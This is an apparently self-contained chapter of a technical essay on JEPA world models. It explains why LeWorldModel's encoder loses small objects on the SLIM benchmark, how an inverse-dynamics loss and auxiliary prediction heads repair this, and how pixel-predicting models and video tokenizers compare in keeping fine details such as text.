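An encoder can easily miss a gas knob, because the knob is small and hardly ever moves. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe a world model that lost even the objects its planner had to push, as well as the pusher it was supposed to control. They ran probes and a planner on the same model, so their experiment connects the information missing from the latent to the planner's failures.

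### LeWorldModel and SIGReg

The model was LeWorldModel (LeWM), which LeCun helped to design. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together, using only recorded frames and actions from the environment where it will plan, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM use frozen encoders. According to *LeWorldModel*, the paper that introduced it, LeWM has about 15 million parameters and takes a few hours to train on one graphics card. Its encoder turns each frame into a single pooled latent of 192 numbers, which helps it plan up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

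SIGReg protects it from collapse. At each training step, SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions, so that each latent becomes one number per direction. A statistical test then measures how far those numbers are from a standard Gaussian distribution, and SIGReg averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T(Z u_m)$$

Here $Z$ is the batch of latents, $u_m$ is a random direction, $M$ is the number of directions and $T$ is the test's measure of the mismatch. If the projections are Gaussian in every direction, the whole distribution is Gaussian too. A collapsed encoder scores badly, because all its latents project to the same point. But the test doesn't use the images, so it can't check what the latents represent.

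LeWM does well on the usual benchmarks. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) ran it with seven random seeds and found an average success rate of 81.2% over four tasks. On PushT, linear probes recovered the positions of the block and the pusher from its latents with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. The LeWM researchers also found that its prediction error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when an object suddenly changed colour. The latents may therefore encode colour only weakly, which would be a problem if two objects differed only in colour.

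### Small objects and a small pusher

Strohm and colleagues wanted to give a planner its goals in words, which requires scenes with several objects to choose between. PushT has only one block, so they built a benchmark called SLIM. In a simulated arena 512 pixels wide, a disc with a radius of 14 pixels pushes coloured objects with a radius of 15 pixels toward coloured zones. Each scene also has a goal picture, and the results below come from planning toward those pictures.

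In the easy tier, the pusher only has to reach a zone. In the medium tier, the pusher, the object and the zone are in a straight line. In the hard tier they are out of line, so the pusher has to steer the object, and in the very hard tier they are far apart. The researchers trained LeWM on 10,000 episodes in which a hand-written program circled, nudged and pushed objects without any goal.

| Controller | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | All |
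|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Best single direction, ignoring the goal | 12% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Scripted controller | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 82% |

LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials across three separately trained models. The same method solved 98% of PushT trials. SLIM's trials can be solved, since a scripted controller that reads positions directly from the simulator solved most of them, and it solved the whole very hard tier when given three times as many steps. LeWM also did worse than driving in one direction, and it failed nearly every trial in the easy tier, where there is nothing to push.

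### What the probes found

A probe trained to find the pusher from LeWM's latents was off by 163 pixels on average. Always guessing the pusher's average position would give an error of about 165. The probe was no better at finding the objects, with an error of 168 pixels. The probe was a small nonlinear network, so the limits of linear probes don't explain these errors.

On SLIM, the predictor's output barely depended on the action. Strohm and colleagues started from one latent, tried 32 random actions, and divided the variance of the 32 predictions by their average squared distance from that latent. The ratio was 0.67 on PushT but only 0.00038 on SLIM. Over ten steps, the prediction error grew to about 12 times the true movement per step, roughly the error a model would make by copying the present latent forward.

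As a result, the latent cost barely varied between action sequences (over 1,000 random sequences, its standard deviation was only 0.1% of its mean), so the planner's choice among candidates was close to arbitrary. When the researchers carried out 64 action sequences in each of 30 easy scenes, the rank correlation between the latent costs and the real results was −0.02.

A probe can't tell apart the latents of two pictures with the pusher in opposite corners. This is very close to a collision, so a better planner wouldn't help.

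Ordinary checks for collapse can miss this kind of failure. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) uses the term "signal collapse" for cases where an encoder represents noise instead of the state of the world. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of observations, such an encoder's latents can have exactly the same variances and correlations as those of an encoder that represents the state.

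### Why the pusher and the objects disappeared

Strohm and colleagues think the cause is how little of the picture responds to actions. When they applied the same kind of random actions to both benchmarks, one planning step changed 0.64% of the pixels on PushT and 0.37% on SLIM, or about 320 and 190 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. PushT's large block moved 27 pixels over 25 small simulation steps, while a typical SLIM object moved 1.1 pixels, because a small disc moving at random rarely hits a small object.

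If the encoder ignores the pusher and the objects, the rest of the scene stays still, and the predictor can copy the current latent forward with almost no error. SIGReg still requires the latents to vary. The coloured zones stay fixed within an episode but differ between episodes, so their positions could provide that variation, as the fixed noise did in Sobal's videos.

The loss compares latents, so the number of pixels an object covers can't enter it directly, but that number probably matters during learning. Moving a small disc barely changes the output of an untrained encoder, so training starts with a weak signal about the disc, while anything that stays still is easy to predict from the start.

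Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, studied systems with unstable motions, such as a pole that tips further and further unless a controller corrects it. They proved that in some linear systems, an encoder can discard every unstable motion and still minimize both the prediction loss and SIGReg. It keeps only the stable part of the state, which the predictor can forecast exactly, and rescales that part into a standard Gaussian. No controller that receives only this latent can keep the pole upright.

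Strohm and colleagues tested their explanation by changing SLIM's physics and training new models. The last two columns show the share of trials solved by LeWM and by a version of it with the repair described below.

| Version of SLIM | Frame changed per step | LeWM | Repaired LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35% | 0.5% | 32.3% |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10% | 10.0% | 55.8% |
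| Same, with an even larger pusher | 1.65% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

(The original version has 0.35% here instead of 0.37% because this test used a slightly different distribution of random actions.)

Making the objects bigger didn't help, but making more of the frame respond to actions raised LeWM's success rate from 0.5% to 53%. The new physics also made the tasks a little easier, but random actions still solved only 4.5% of the trials in the last version.

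Two other explanations failed. Dividing or multiplying SIGReg's weight by three left LeWM with at most one success in 400 trials, so a badly chosen weight didn't cause the failure. A LeWM trained on scenes with only one object was still insensitive to actions, so the failure doesn't depend on having to track several objects.

The result for larger objects fits the explanation less well than it first seems to. The percentages in the table come from random actions, but LeWM was trained on data from a program that pushed objects deliberately. In the original training data, the object that moved most shifted by about 7 pixels per planning step. Doubling an object's radius roughly doubles the number of pixels that such a shift changes, yet the encoder still lost the objects. The pusher's size may matter more, since the pusher was two to three times as wide in the versions where LeWM began to work,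 but Strohm and colleagues leave open whether the pusher or the objects made the difference. Each result in the table also comes from a single training run.

The fraction of the frame that changes doesn't determine success by itself either. LeWM solved only 10% of trials when 1.10% of the frame changed, even though its predictions had become sensitive to actions. It solves PushT easily, although only about half as much of the frame changes there.

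### Predictable details can be lost too

The actions determine where the pusher goes, and the objects stay still unless something hits them, so nothing in this failure depends on chance. The objects were predictable, relevant and at least partly controllable, but the encoder still lost them, as Sobal's JEPAs lost the dot that followed the actions. SLIM is therefore a different kind of counterexample from the die or the batch number.

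The experiment doesn't count against LeCun's case for ignoring unpredictable details, because by his criteria a good encoder would have kept the pusher, whose movements are informative and easy to predict. But it adds to the evidence that a JEPA can also omit details it could predict. A detail's influence on the loss depends on how much it affects prediction error, not on its importance, and a predictable detail can have too little effect for the model to learn it.

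For a household robot, losing small objects could be a more common problem than randomness. A pill rolling off the table changes only a few pixels, compared with thousands for a curtain moving in the wind.

### Recovering the action from the latents

Strohm and colleagues repaired LeWM by adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which uses the same training signal as the action-recovery method in Sobal's comparison. A small network $h$ predicts the action from two successive latents:

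$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inverse}} = \| h(s_t, s_{t+1}) - a_t \|^2$$

where $s_t$ is the latent at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. If the encoder ignores the pusher, the two latents contain no clue to the action and this loss stays high. The researchers applied the same network to pairs that contained a predicted latent, so that the predictor would preserve the information too. They removed the network after training, so planning worked exactly as before.

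The success rate, averaged over three training runs, rose from 0.3% to 34.8%. The probe now located the pusher to within 8.5 pixels and the objects to within 15. On the easy tier, the rank correlation between latent costs and real results rose from −0.02 to 0.84.

Several controls, each from one training run, show where the gain came from.

| Inverse-dynamics loss applied to | Trials solved |
|---|---|
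| Nothing (plain LeWM) | 0% |
| Predicted latents only | 1.0% |
| Encoder's latents only | 29.0% |
| Both | 36.8% |
| Both, with the actions shuffled | 0.3% |

Most of the effect came from changing the encoder. When the researchers trained the same network on shuffled actions, the gain vanished, so the extra parameters and computation weren't responsible for it. They also tried a frozen DINOv2 encoder, compressing its output to LeWM's 192 numbers. With this encoder, the model solved 4.8% of trials without the inverse-dynamics loss and 16.3% with it. Using a strong general-purpose encoder therefore didn't replace training the encoder with that loss, though the compression may have removed some useful detail.

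It is surprising that the objects came back, because the loss directly rewards keeping the pusher, while an object's position usually gives no information about the action. Strohm and colleagues report this as an empirical finding. One possible reason is that once the latent includes the pusher, the objects help to predict where the pusher will be blocked, so they become useful in the same way as the coloured light in the experiment by Levy and colleagues.

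The repaired model still pushes objects poorly. It solved 99% of the easy tier but only 24% of the medium tier, where driving in one well-chosen direction solved 20%. Its 16% on the hard tier is better evidence of goal-directed pushing, because ignoring the goal never worked there. With an encoder four times as large, the repaired model solved only 3.3% of trials overall, and the probe's error in locating the objects rose to 72 pixels.

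The action-sensitivity ratio is useful as a warning. Of 28 trained models, every one with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that level, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a model can plan.

### Other reports from 2026

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* provides the closest independent result. Its simplest test has a white ball that bounces on its own and a red ball that moves only in response to actions. The planner has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. Distances between LeWM's latents correlated with differences in the white ball's position (rank correlation 0.42) but not with differences in the red ball's (−0.01). LeWM solved 1.1% of trials. Replacing SIGReg with VISReg, a newer anti-collapse term, did not fix the problem, but training the model to output the balls' positions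 raised the success rate to 92.4%.

The encoder kept one small moving ball and lost the other, so this result supports the general lesson but not every part of Strohm's explanation. The paper also measured only distances between latents, so a probe might still have been able to recover the red ball from them. In that case, the ball was an outweighed detail rather than a collision.

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a milder failure on a standard benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. In one case, LeWM's planner chose a plan that left the cube 10 cm from its goal, though another candidate would have brought it within 1.5 cm. They removed any prediction error by encoding pictures of both real outcomes, and the latent cost was still lower for the worse outcome (207) than for the better one (345). LeWM succeeded in about 70% of trials on this task, so its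 latents must have preserved a good deal of information about the cube.

An experiment on underwater salvage gives weaker evidence. In *Underwater C3-JEPA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a LeWM-style model on recordings of a simulated underwater robot. Probes recovered much less information about the task from this model than from their own model. But their own model starts from DINOv3's features and receives hints about which parts of the picture are the gripper and the target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

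Some LeWM failures don't involve a lost detail. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The paper concludes that the model already had the information it needed, but the planner's cost function couldn't use it. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) describes a similar pattern in a LeWM he built for Super Mario Bros. It steered Mario to within a few pixels of nearby goals but couldn't reliably get him over the first large obstacle.

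Losing an object is sometimes harmless. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) turned a related model's predictions back into pictures. On a version of PushT with extra objects irrelevant to the task, the pictures showed the block in the right place, though its rotation was blurred, and the extra objects were almost completely missing. This is the selective representation LeCun hopes for, but it works only if the same objects are irrelevant every time. In SLIM, the purple object may be the target in one trial and a distraction in the next.

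## Whether models that predict pixels keep these details

When any object in a scene may be the next target, the obvious alternative to a JEPA is a model that predicts every pixel of the next frame. Leaving out SLIM's purple object would then cause an error, but that error may be so small that training does little to reduce it.

### Area and contrast

Suppose a frame has 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and a warning light covers 10 by 10 of them. That is 100 pixels out of 50,176, or 0.2%. If a model misses a change that covers $A$ pixels and alters each by $c$, its squared error rises by

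$$A c^2$$

The table applies this to some invented changes.

| Change the model misses | Pixels | Change per pixel | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light comes on | 100 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Same light, but faint | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Whole room gets slightly darker | 50,176 | 0.03 | 45 |
| Curtain moves | 6,000 | 0.2 | 240 |

Missing the warning light adds about half as much to the model's error as getting the room's brightness slightly wrong. The average error is even smaller when the light is rarely on. If the light is on in a fraction $p$ of frames and the model has no information about which ones, its average error from the light is $Ac^2p(1-p)$, which is 6.25 for a light that is on half the time and 0.025 for one that is on in one frame in a thousand.

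A pixel loss still has an important advantage over a JEPA's loss, because leaving out a visible detail never lowers it. A pixel model's targets are recorded frames, whereas a JEPA can lower its loss by removing the detail from its own targets. A label that is visible now will usually be visible in the next frame too, and the model needs the label's text to draw it. This favors keeping the label even if nothing else in the video depends on it. But if the latent is too small to hold every detail, training keeps the ones that reduce the error most, and keeping a small label reduces it very little.

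Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, show how a small latent can lose a detail. Like Huang's test, theirs mixes a four-number signal with a distractor. Their distractor also has four numbers. An autoencoder with four latent numbers lost almost all of the signal as the distractor grew stronger, while a JEPA kept most of it. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. With a strong distractor, the first four directions contained mainly the distractor. The next four contained the signal, which could be recovered from them better than from the JEPA. A latent of eight numbers could therefore have kept both.

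Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder that reconstructs the observation from a longer latent but uses only the latent's four most predictable numbers for prediction. This model matched or beat the JEPA in this simple linear world. Such a model could keep a die's face in its longer latent, though not among the numbers selected for prediction.

### What reconstruction learns first

LeCun's side of the argument has experimental support too. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) used PCA to split small photographs into components. A classifier trained on only the high-variance components, which accounted for 90% of the variation in the pixels, reached 45% accuracy. Another, trained on low-variance components that accounted for only 20%, reached 55%. Autoencoders learn the high-variance components first, so they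 learn the features that help most with recognition last. Models with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on ten ImageNet categories, so a low error doesn't guarantee useful features.

The experiment's result fits I-JEPA's lead over masked autoencoders at classifying images. It also suggests that recognition depends on finer detail that a pixel loss gives too little weight. In photographs, most of the variance comes from broad areas of light and dark, and less comes from edges and fine textures.

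Backgrounds make the mismatch worse. For images without backgrounds, Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification needed much the same features. When Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza repeated the PCA test on lines of handwriting, which have blank backgrounds, they got the opposite result. A text reader trained on the high-variance directions did nearly as well as one trained on complete images, and one trained on the low-variance directions could read almost nothing. A pixel loss therefore favors the text in these images, which helps explain why the masked autoencoder beat the JEPAs at transcription. The same loss would give much less weight to the dose on the nurse's medicine tray.

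### Enemies and rewards in Atari games

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for predicting pixels in world models. It introduced DIAMOND, an agent that learns to play Atari games inside a world model that generates images. The world model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in a few steps to produce the next frame.

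DIAMOND was compared with IRIS, an earlier agent whose world model compresses each frame into a short sequence of discrete codes and predicts the next codes. Both models learned from the same 100,000 frames of expert play. In IRIS's predictions for *Asterix*, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and into a reward again over four consecutive frames. The bricks and the score changed inconsistently in *Breakout*, as did the small blue dots that the player collects in *Road Runner*. DIAMOND's predictions had none of these errors.

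An error of a few pixels matters a lot if it turns something the agent should avoid into something it should collect. The table shows average scores after about two hours of play, including those for three games in which DIAMOND did badly.

| Game | IRIS | Best of five earlier world-model agents | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 854 | 1,128 | 3,699 |
| *Breakout* | 84 | 84 | 133 |
| *Road Runner* | 9,615 | 17,564 | 20,673 |
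| *Bank Heist* | 53 | 649 | 20 |
| *Battle Zone* | 13,074 | 13,540 | 4,702 |
| *Up'n Down* | 3,546 | 15,982 | 3,856 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, DIAMOND averaged 1.46 over 26 games, compared with 1.27 for the best earlier agent (STORM) and 1.05 for IRIS. Much of its lead over STORM came from a few games. Averaging only the middle half of the results gives 0.641 for DIAMOND and 0.636 for STORM.

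IRIS gets its codes from an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images, so it isn't a JEPA. Its errors show that a model can train on pixels and still lose small objects when it compresses the images. Alonso and colleagues note that using more codes per frame reduces this loss of detail but takes more computation. DIAMOND avoids this compression and produces better pictures. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because DIAMOND needed only 3 passes through its network per frame, compared with 16 for IRIS.

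Models that predict pixels can still blur unpredictable details or get them wrong. In *Boxing*, the agent controls the white boxer, but the black boxer's moves are unpredictable. When DIAMOND removed all the noise in one step, it drew the white boxer sharply and the black one as a blur of possible positions. With several steps, it drew both sharply, but it picked one possible position for the black boxer, which might not be the real one.

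DIAMOND can also lose details it has already shown. In a version trained on the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, walking up to a wall could make the model generate a different weapon or part of the map. The model receives only a few recent frames, so it has no record of anything that appeared only in earlier frames.

### Text and objects in generated video

Most large video generators compress their frames. A tokenizer, usually an autoencoder, turns the video into a smaller set of numbers or codes. The generator predicts these, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. If the tokenizer loses a word that appears in a frame, the generator can't recover it from the compressed version.

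In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without any prediction. They passed videos through several tokenizers and used a text-recognition program to check whether the words were still readable. The table gives the percentage of words read correctly when the shorter side of each video was 256 pixels. Compression of 4 × 8 × 8 means the tokenizer shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width.

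| Tokenizer | Compression | Small text | Average over all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | none | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Hunyuan-Video | 4 × 8 × 8 | 26.9% | 61.2% |
| CogVideoX | 4 × 8 × 8 | 24.8% | 61.2% |
| Step-Video | 8 × 16 × 16 | 17.4% | 53.7% |
| Cosmos | 4 × 8 × 8 | 5.8% | 45.4% |
| Cosmos | 8 × 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 18.6% |

Even the best of these tokenizers made most of the small text unreadable, though resizing alone left three quarters of it readable. All of them learn to reconstruct video, so the loss happened even without latent prediction.

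Ordinary measures of picture quality can miss the loss of detail. On still images containing text, the tokenizer UniTok preserved 44.6% of the words and VA-VAE preserved 37.0%, yet VA-VAE had the better pixel score (21.9 dB against 20.6 dB). The likely reason, given in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), is that a small error in a pen stroke hardly changes the pixel score but can make a character unrecognisable.

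Compression mattered more than training data in one test by Wu and colleagues. Halving the compression in height and width raised the share of readable words from 3.0% to 26.0%. Adding 230,000 text-rich images to the training data then raised it only to 27.5%. Designing a tokenizer for text can help much more. *InsightTok* (2026) describes a tokenizer designed for text and faces. Its share of correctly read words was nearly 29 percentage points higher than that of the next best tokenizer with the same compression.

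There is less measured evidence about whether objects persist. In October 2026, Google announced Genie 4, a model that generates worlds people can move through. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3 (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds*). But Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). A scene could look consistent for two minutes, long enough for a robot to fetch a box from the next room, while the dose printed on the box changed. Only selected testers had access at launch, which limits who can check for such changes (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

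### Capacity spent on the background

A model that predicts every pixel must also predict details irrelevant to its task. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested this with DreamerV3, whose training includes reconstruction. They trained it on six simulated movement tasks, such as making a cheetah run, first with the normal static background and then with a new photographic background at every step.

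The paper's own model, TaskSense, filters the image before encoding it. It divides each 64 by 64 pixel frame into 64 square cells, darkens those it classifies as unimportant, and reconstructs only the filtered image. A penalty encourages it to keep few cells, and an inverse-dynamics loss, like the one that repaired LeWM, encourages it to keep those that reveal the agent's actions. The table shows average scores.

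| Model | Static background | Changing photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 777 | 397 |
| TaskSense | 708 | 490 |

The changing photographs cut DreamerV3's score by about half. TaskSense did better on all six tasks with photographs, though both models nearly failed two of them. Islam and Huber write that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on static backgrounds, but on Walker Run with a static background, TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. The results don't show whether a larger DreamerV3 would have had enough capacity for both the background and the task.

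Islam and Huber cite other ways to stop distractors from filling the latent. Task-Informed Abstraction, a 2021 method, trains a second world model to absorb the distractors, and several other methods don't reconstruct images at all. Training on rewards alone also avoids the background, but often gives too weak a signal for learning good visual features.

In the cheetah task, TaskSense's filter kept the legs but suppressed even the animal's torso, because the legs reveal the most about the action. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat whatever reveals the action as relevant to the task. That works for running, but a warning light that nobody has responded to yet reveals nothing about the robot's action, so the filter could suppress it along with the wallpaper.

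### Pictures recovered from frozen encoders

Representation autoencoders greatly reduce the contrast between predicting pixels, which has so far seemed to keep details, and predicting latents, which has seemed to drop them. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze existing encoders and trained only a decoder to turn the encoders' patch latents back into pictures. The table gives the reconstruction FID, which compares the statistics of a set of reconstructed images with those of the originals. Lower is better.

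| Encoder | How it learned | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | Reconstructing pixels | 0.16 |
| DINOv2 | Matching latents, no captions | 0.49 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 0.53 |
| SD-VAE (a standard image tokenizer) | Reconstructing pixels | 0.62 |

By this measure, DINOv2's latents produced better images than SD-VAE's, even though only SD-VAE was trained to reconstruct images. SD-VAE also compresses images much more heavily, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Still, the result strongly suggests that DINOv2 keeps more than general meaning.

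Small text came out worse. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, trained decoders on different image collections. The scores are again reconstruction FIDs.

| Encoder | Decoder's training images | Photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, frozen | ImageNet | 0.46 | 2.64 |
| SigLIP 2, frozen | Web and computer-generated images | 0.44 | 2.41 |
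| SigLIP 2, frozen | Same, plus images of text | 0.44 | 1.62 |
| Web-DINO, frozen | Same, plus images of text | 0.39 | 1.37 |
| FLUX tokenizer | Its own | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Without images of text in its training, the decoder couldn't reproduce the fine shapes of letters. Adding such images improved the FID score a lot, though the encoder hadn't changed. The decoder may have learned to use information about pen strokes that was already in the latents, or it may have learned to draw more convincing letters. FID can't distinguish these possibilities, because it compares whole collections of images. A decoder that swapped every "50 mg" and "5 mg" could score very well if it drew them crisply.

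Much of the missing detail is in the encoder's earlier layers, but a planner normally uses the output of the last one. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, added up the outputs of the last 23 of DINOv3's 24 layers and trained a decoder on the sum. The pixel score rose from 18.9 dB to 27.0 dB, which means the squared error fell by a factor of about 6.5. Accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories was 85.2%, compared with 85.4% before.

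The difference also appeared when Singh and colleagues trained world models to predict what a moving robot's camera would film. When the model used only the last layer, a building could have a different number of windows in frames a quarter of a second apart. Video from their improved model flickered much less, and they attribute a large part of the gain to the earlier layers. A planner might benefit from the same change, but the earlier layers also contain more about texture and light, so texture and light could also count for more in the latent cost.

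### Drawing a detail and counting it

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that predicting exact pixels shouldn't be the final aim of a world model, but that reconstruction is a good way to find out what its representation has lost. This is sensible if the test measures the detail in question. For the reasons above, a general picture score isn't enough to show whether the representation has kept a dose.

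A realistic picture isn't enough either. Zheng and colleagues trained their decoder partly with an adversarial loss, which is lower when a second network classifies the decoder's pictures as real photographs. If the latent contains only "a white box with a label", the decoder can lower this loss by drawing a plausible label. It may draw the right one when the box is a common brand, but it can't recover a random batch number.

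*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) used random access codes, which make this kind of guessing nearly useless. An attack recovered 21 and 22 of 24 codes from the internal image data of two models that have no separate vision encoder. It recovered none from Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which do have one, although it could find where the text was in InternVL. The encoders may still have kept the codes in a form that the attack couldn't use.

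Even a decoder that got every code right would show only that the latents differ. A decoder can learn to turn a tiny latent difference between 5 mg and 50 mg into a clear extra zero, but plain latent distance doesn't amplify that difference, so other details could still outweigh the dose.

Decoding the predicted latent and comparing the picture with the goal pixel by pixel doesn't help either, because area and contrast would then determine the planner's score, just as they determine a pixel loss. With the numbers from the first table, a plan that leaves the warning light in the wrong state has an error of 25, while one that gets the light right in a slightly darker room has an error of 45, so the planner chooses the first plan.

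## Training the encoder to keep what matters

Neither latent prediction nor pixel prediction gives a warning light more weight because somebody needs it. Engineers can make the encoder more likely to represent the light by changing its training, mainly through extra outputs, recorded actions, losses on every patch, captions, or a different choice of images. Each method assumes that certain details are important.

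### Extra prediction heads

The most direct remedy is the one LeCun suggested, a small network (a "head") that learns to output a variable known to matter. Let $v(o)$ be that variable for an image $o$, such as the dose printed on a box, and let $h$ be the head. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}\|P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1})\|^2 + \lambda R(E) + \alpha \operatorname{mean}\|h(E(o_t)) - v(o_t)\|^2$$

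The first two terms are the prediction error and the anti-collapse term, as before. The last term stays high if the encoder leaves the dose out of its representation.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, proved that such a head keeps images with different values of $v$ from sharing a latent in a deterministic world, and does the same for images that lead to different values of $v$ after the same actions. The proof assumes that training brings both the prediction error and the head's error to zero. If two images with different values of $v$ shared a latent, the head would give the same output for both. If the values differed only after later actions, the predictor would return the same latents for both images at every later step, and the head would eventually be wrong about one of them.

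They tested this with images of zero to eight objects, where each action added or removed one object. The head learned only whether an image contained the rewarded number of objects. The latents formed nine clusters, one for each count, because each count is a different number of additions or removals away from the rewarded one. Training with a head can therefore make an encoder represent more than the variable the head predicts. Without the head, the encoder collapsed, since this version had no anti-collapse term.

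But a decoder couldn't recover the objects' shape, colour or position from these latents, so they are ideal for counting but no use for finding the red triangle later. The theorem also guarantees only that two latents differ, not by how much, so other details could still outweigh the dose.

A head of this kind raised planning success from 1.1% to 92.4% in the bouncing-ball experiment. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* also reports harder versions of the task, with more white balls to avoid and goals further away.

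| White balls | LeWM, goal 4 steps away | With head, 4 steps | With head, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 92.4% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 81.2% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 67.2% | 13.0% |

On four standard tasks, where LeWM already worked, the head added only two to five points. Its targets were the positions and sizes of objects, taken from the simulator. In real videos an object detector could supply them, but two boxes with different doses would have the same target. For objects that look identical, the target is a sum over all of them, so swapping two leaves it unchanged. This avoids numbering them arbitrarily, but the head then can't train the encoder to tell them apart.

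A head can predict reward instead of a named variable. Pendharkar added one to the JEPA that had lost the random bit in the corner of the image, and a probe then read the bit with 100% accuracy. The reward head kept relevant features, whether or not the agent controlled them, but not irrelevant ones. Accuracy was still 77% with rewards on only 2% of the transitions. This is the best evidence that training can preserve an unpredictable detail without reconstructing everything. However, the images were tiny, and the reward already specified the task.

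Jha and colleagues used reward prediction to reorganise the latents of Dreamer 4, a much larger world model. On tasks without distractions, the modified model's normalised score was 14% higher than the original's, but only 0.199. They kept the image encoder frozen, so reward prediction couldn't restore any information the encoder had lost.

A value head also predicts future reward, so it can train the encoder to represent an open gas knob before anything has gone wrong. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) applies this idea to distances. As Huang describes it, training shapes the latent space so that the distance to a goal approximates the value of a state for reaching that goal. This could give an outweighed detail more influence, but only if the values used in training depend on that detail.

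Hand-chosen heads already work in household robotics. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a clothes-folding system that came first online and second offline in the LeHome Challenge. The system, which isn't a JEPA, has heads that predict success, completion and what the scene will look like 30 frames later. The designer knew beforehand that the robot would be folding clothes, and so could choose what the heads should predict.

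### Recovering the action

An inverse-dynamics loss needs no labels except the recorded actions. Using one assumes that the important things are those the agent's actions change. On SLIM's small objects, the loss raised LeWM's success rate from 0.3% to 34.8%. Strohm and colleagues found that it also raised success on PushT from 53% to 83% when the planner looked twice as far ahead as in training.

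*No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) replaces SIGReg with a related loss. For each pair of successive latents in a batch of $N$, a small network has to identify which of the $N$ recorded actions came between them. A collapsed encoder gives the network the same input every time, so the average loss can't fall below $\log N$, the loss from guessing. The table compares planning success over three training runs.

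| Task | SIGReg | Identifying the action |
|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Move a two-joint arm to a pose | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Push a T-shaped block (PushT) | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Move a cube with a robot arm | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Scene with a drawer, window, buttons and cube | 58.0% | 80.0% |

The gain on the last task is large, especially since random actions solved about 52% of its trials. The drop on PushT is more relevant to lost details. Boylan and Hokamp attribute it to the agent's weak control over the block, which means the block's state helps little in identifying the action. Removing SIGReg may also have contributed, since Strohm and colleagues kept it and saw almost no drop on PushT at the usual planning distance.

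A traffic light is a harder case because a driver's actions don't change it. Two successive views of the road show whether the car moved or waited, so an encoder can drop the light's colour and still keep everything needed to recover the action. Similarly, an encoder can drop the face a die lands on, because the arm's movement is enough to show the throw.

### What information is enough for control

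In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) made this problem precise by asking whether latents that maximise a given kind of information always allow an agent to act optimally. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, and a vertical bar means "given". The results below use $s$ for latents and $a$ for actions.

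| Objective | What it maximises | Enough for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(s_{t+1};\, s_t, a_t)$ | Yes |
| State only | $I(s_{t+k};\, s_t)$ | No |
| Inverse | $I(a_t;\, s_{t+k} \mid s_t)$ | No |

Their counterexample for the inverse objective has two starting states. In one, the first of two actions leads to a reward, and in the other, the second action does. The states that follow are all distinct, so they reveal the action even if the two starting states share a latent. But an agent that receives only this latent can't choose correctly in both states, and it earned half the best possible return. Adding a prediction of the current reward didn't fix this, because both starting states have the same reward.

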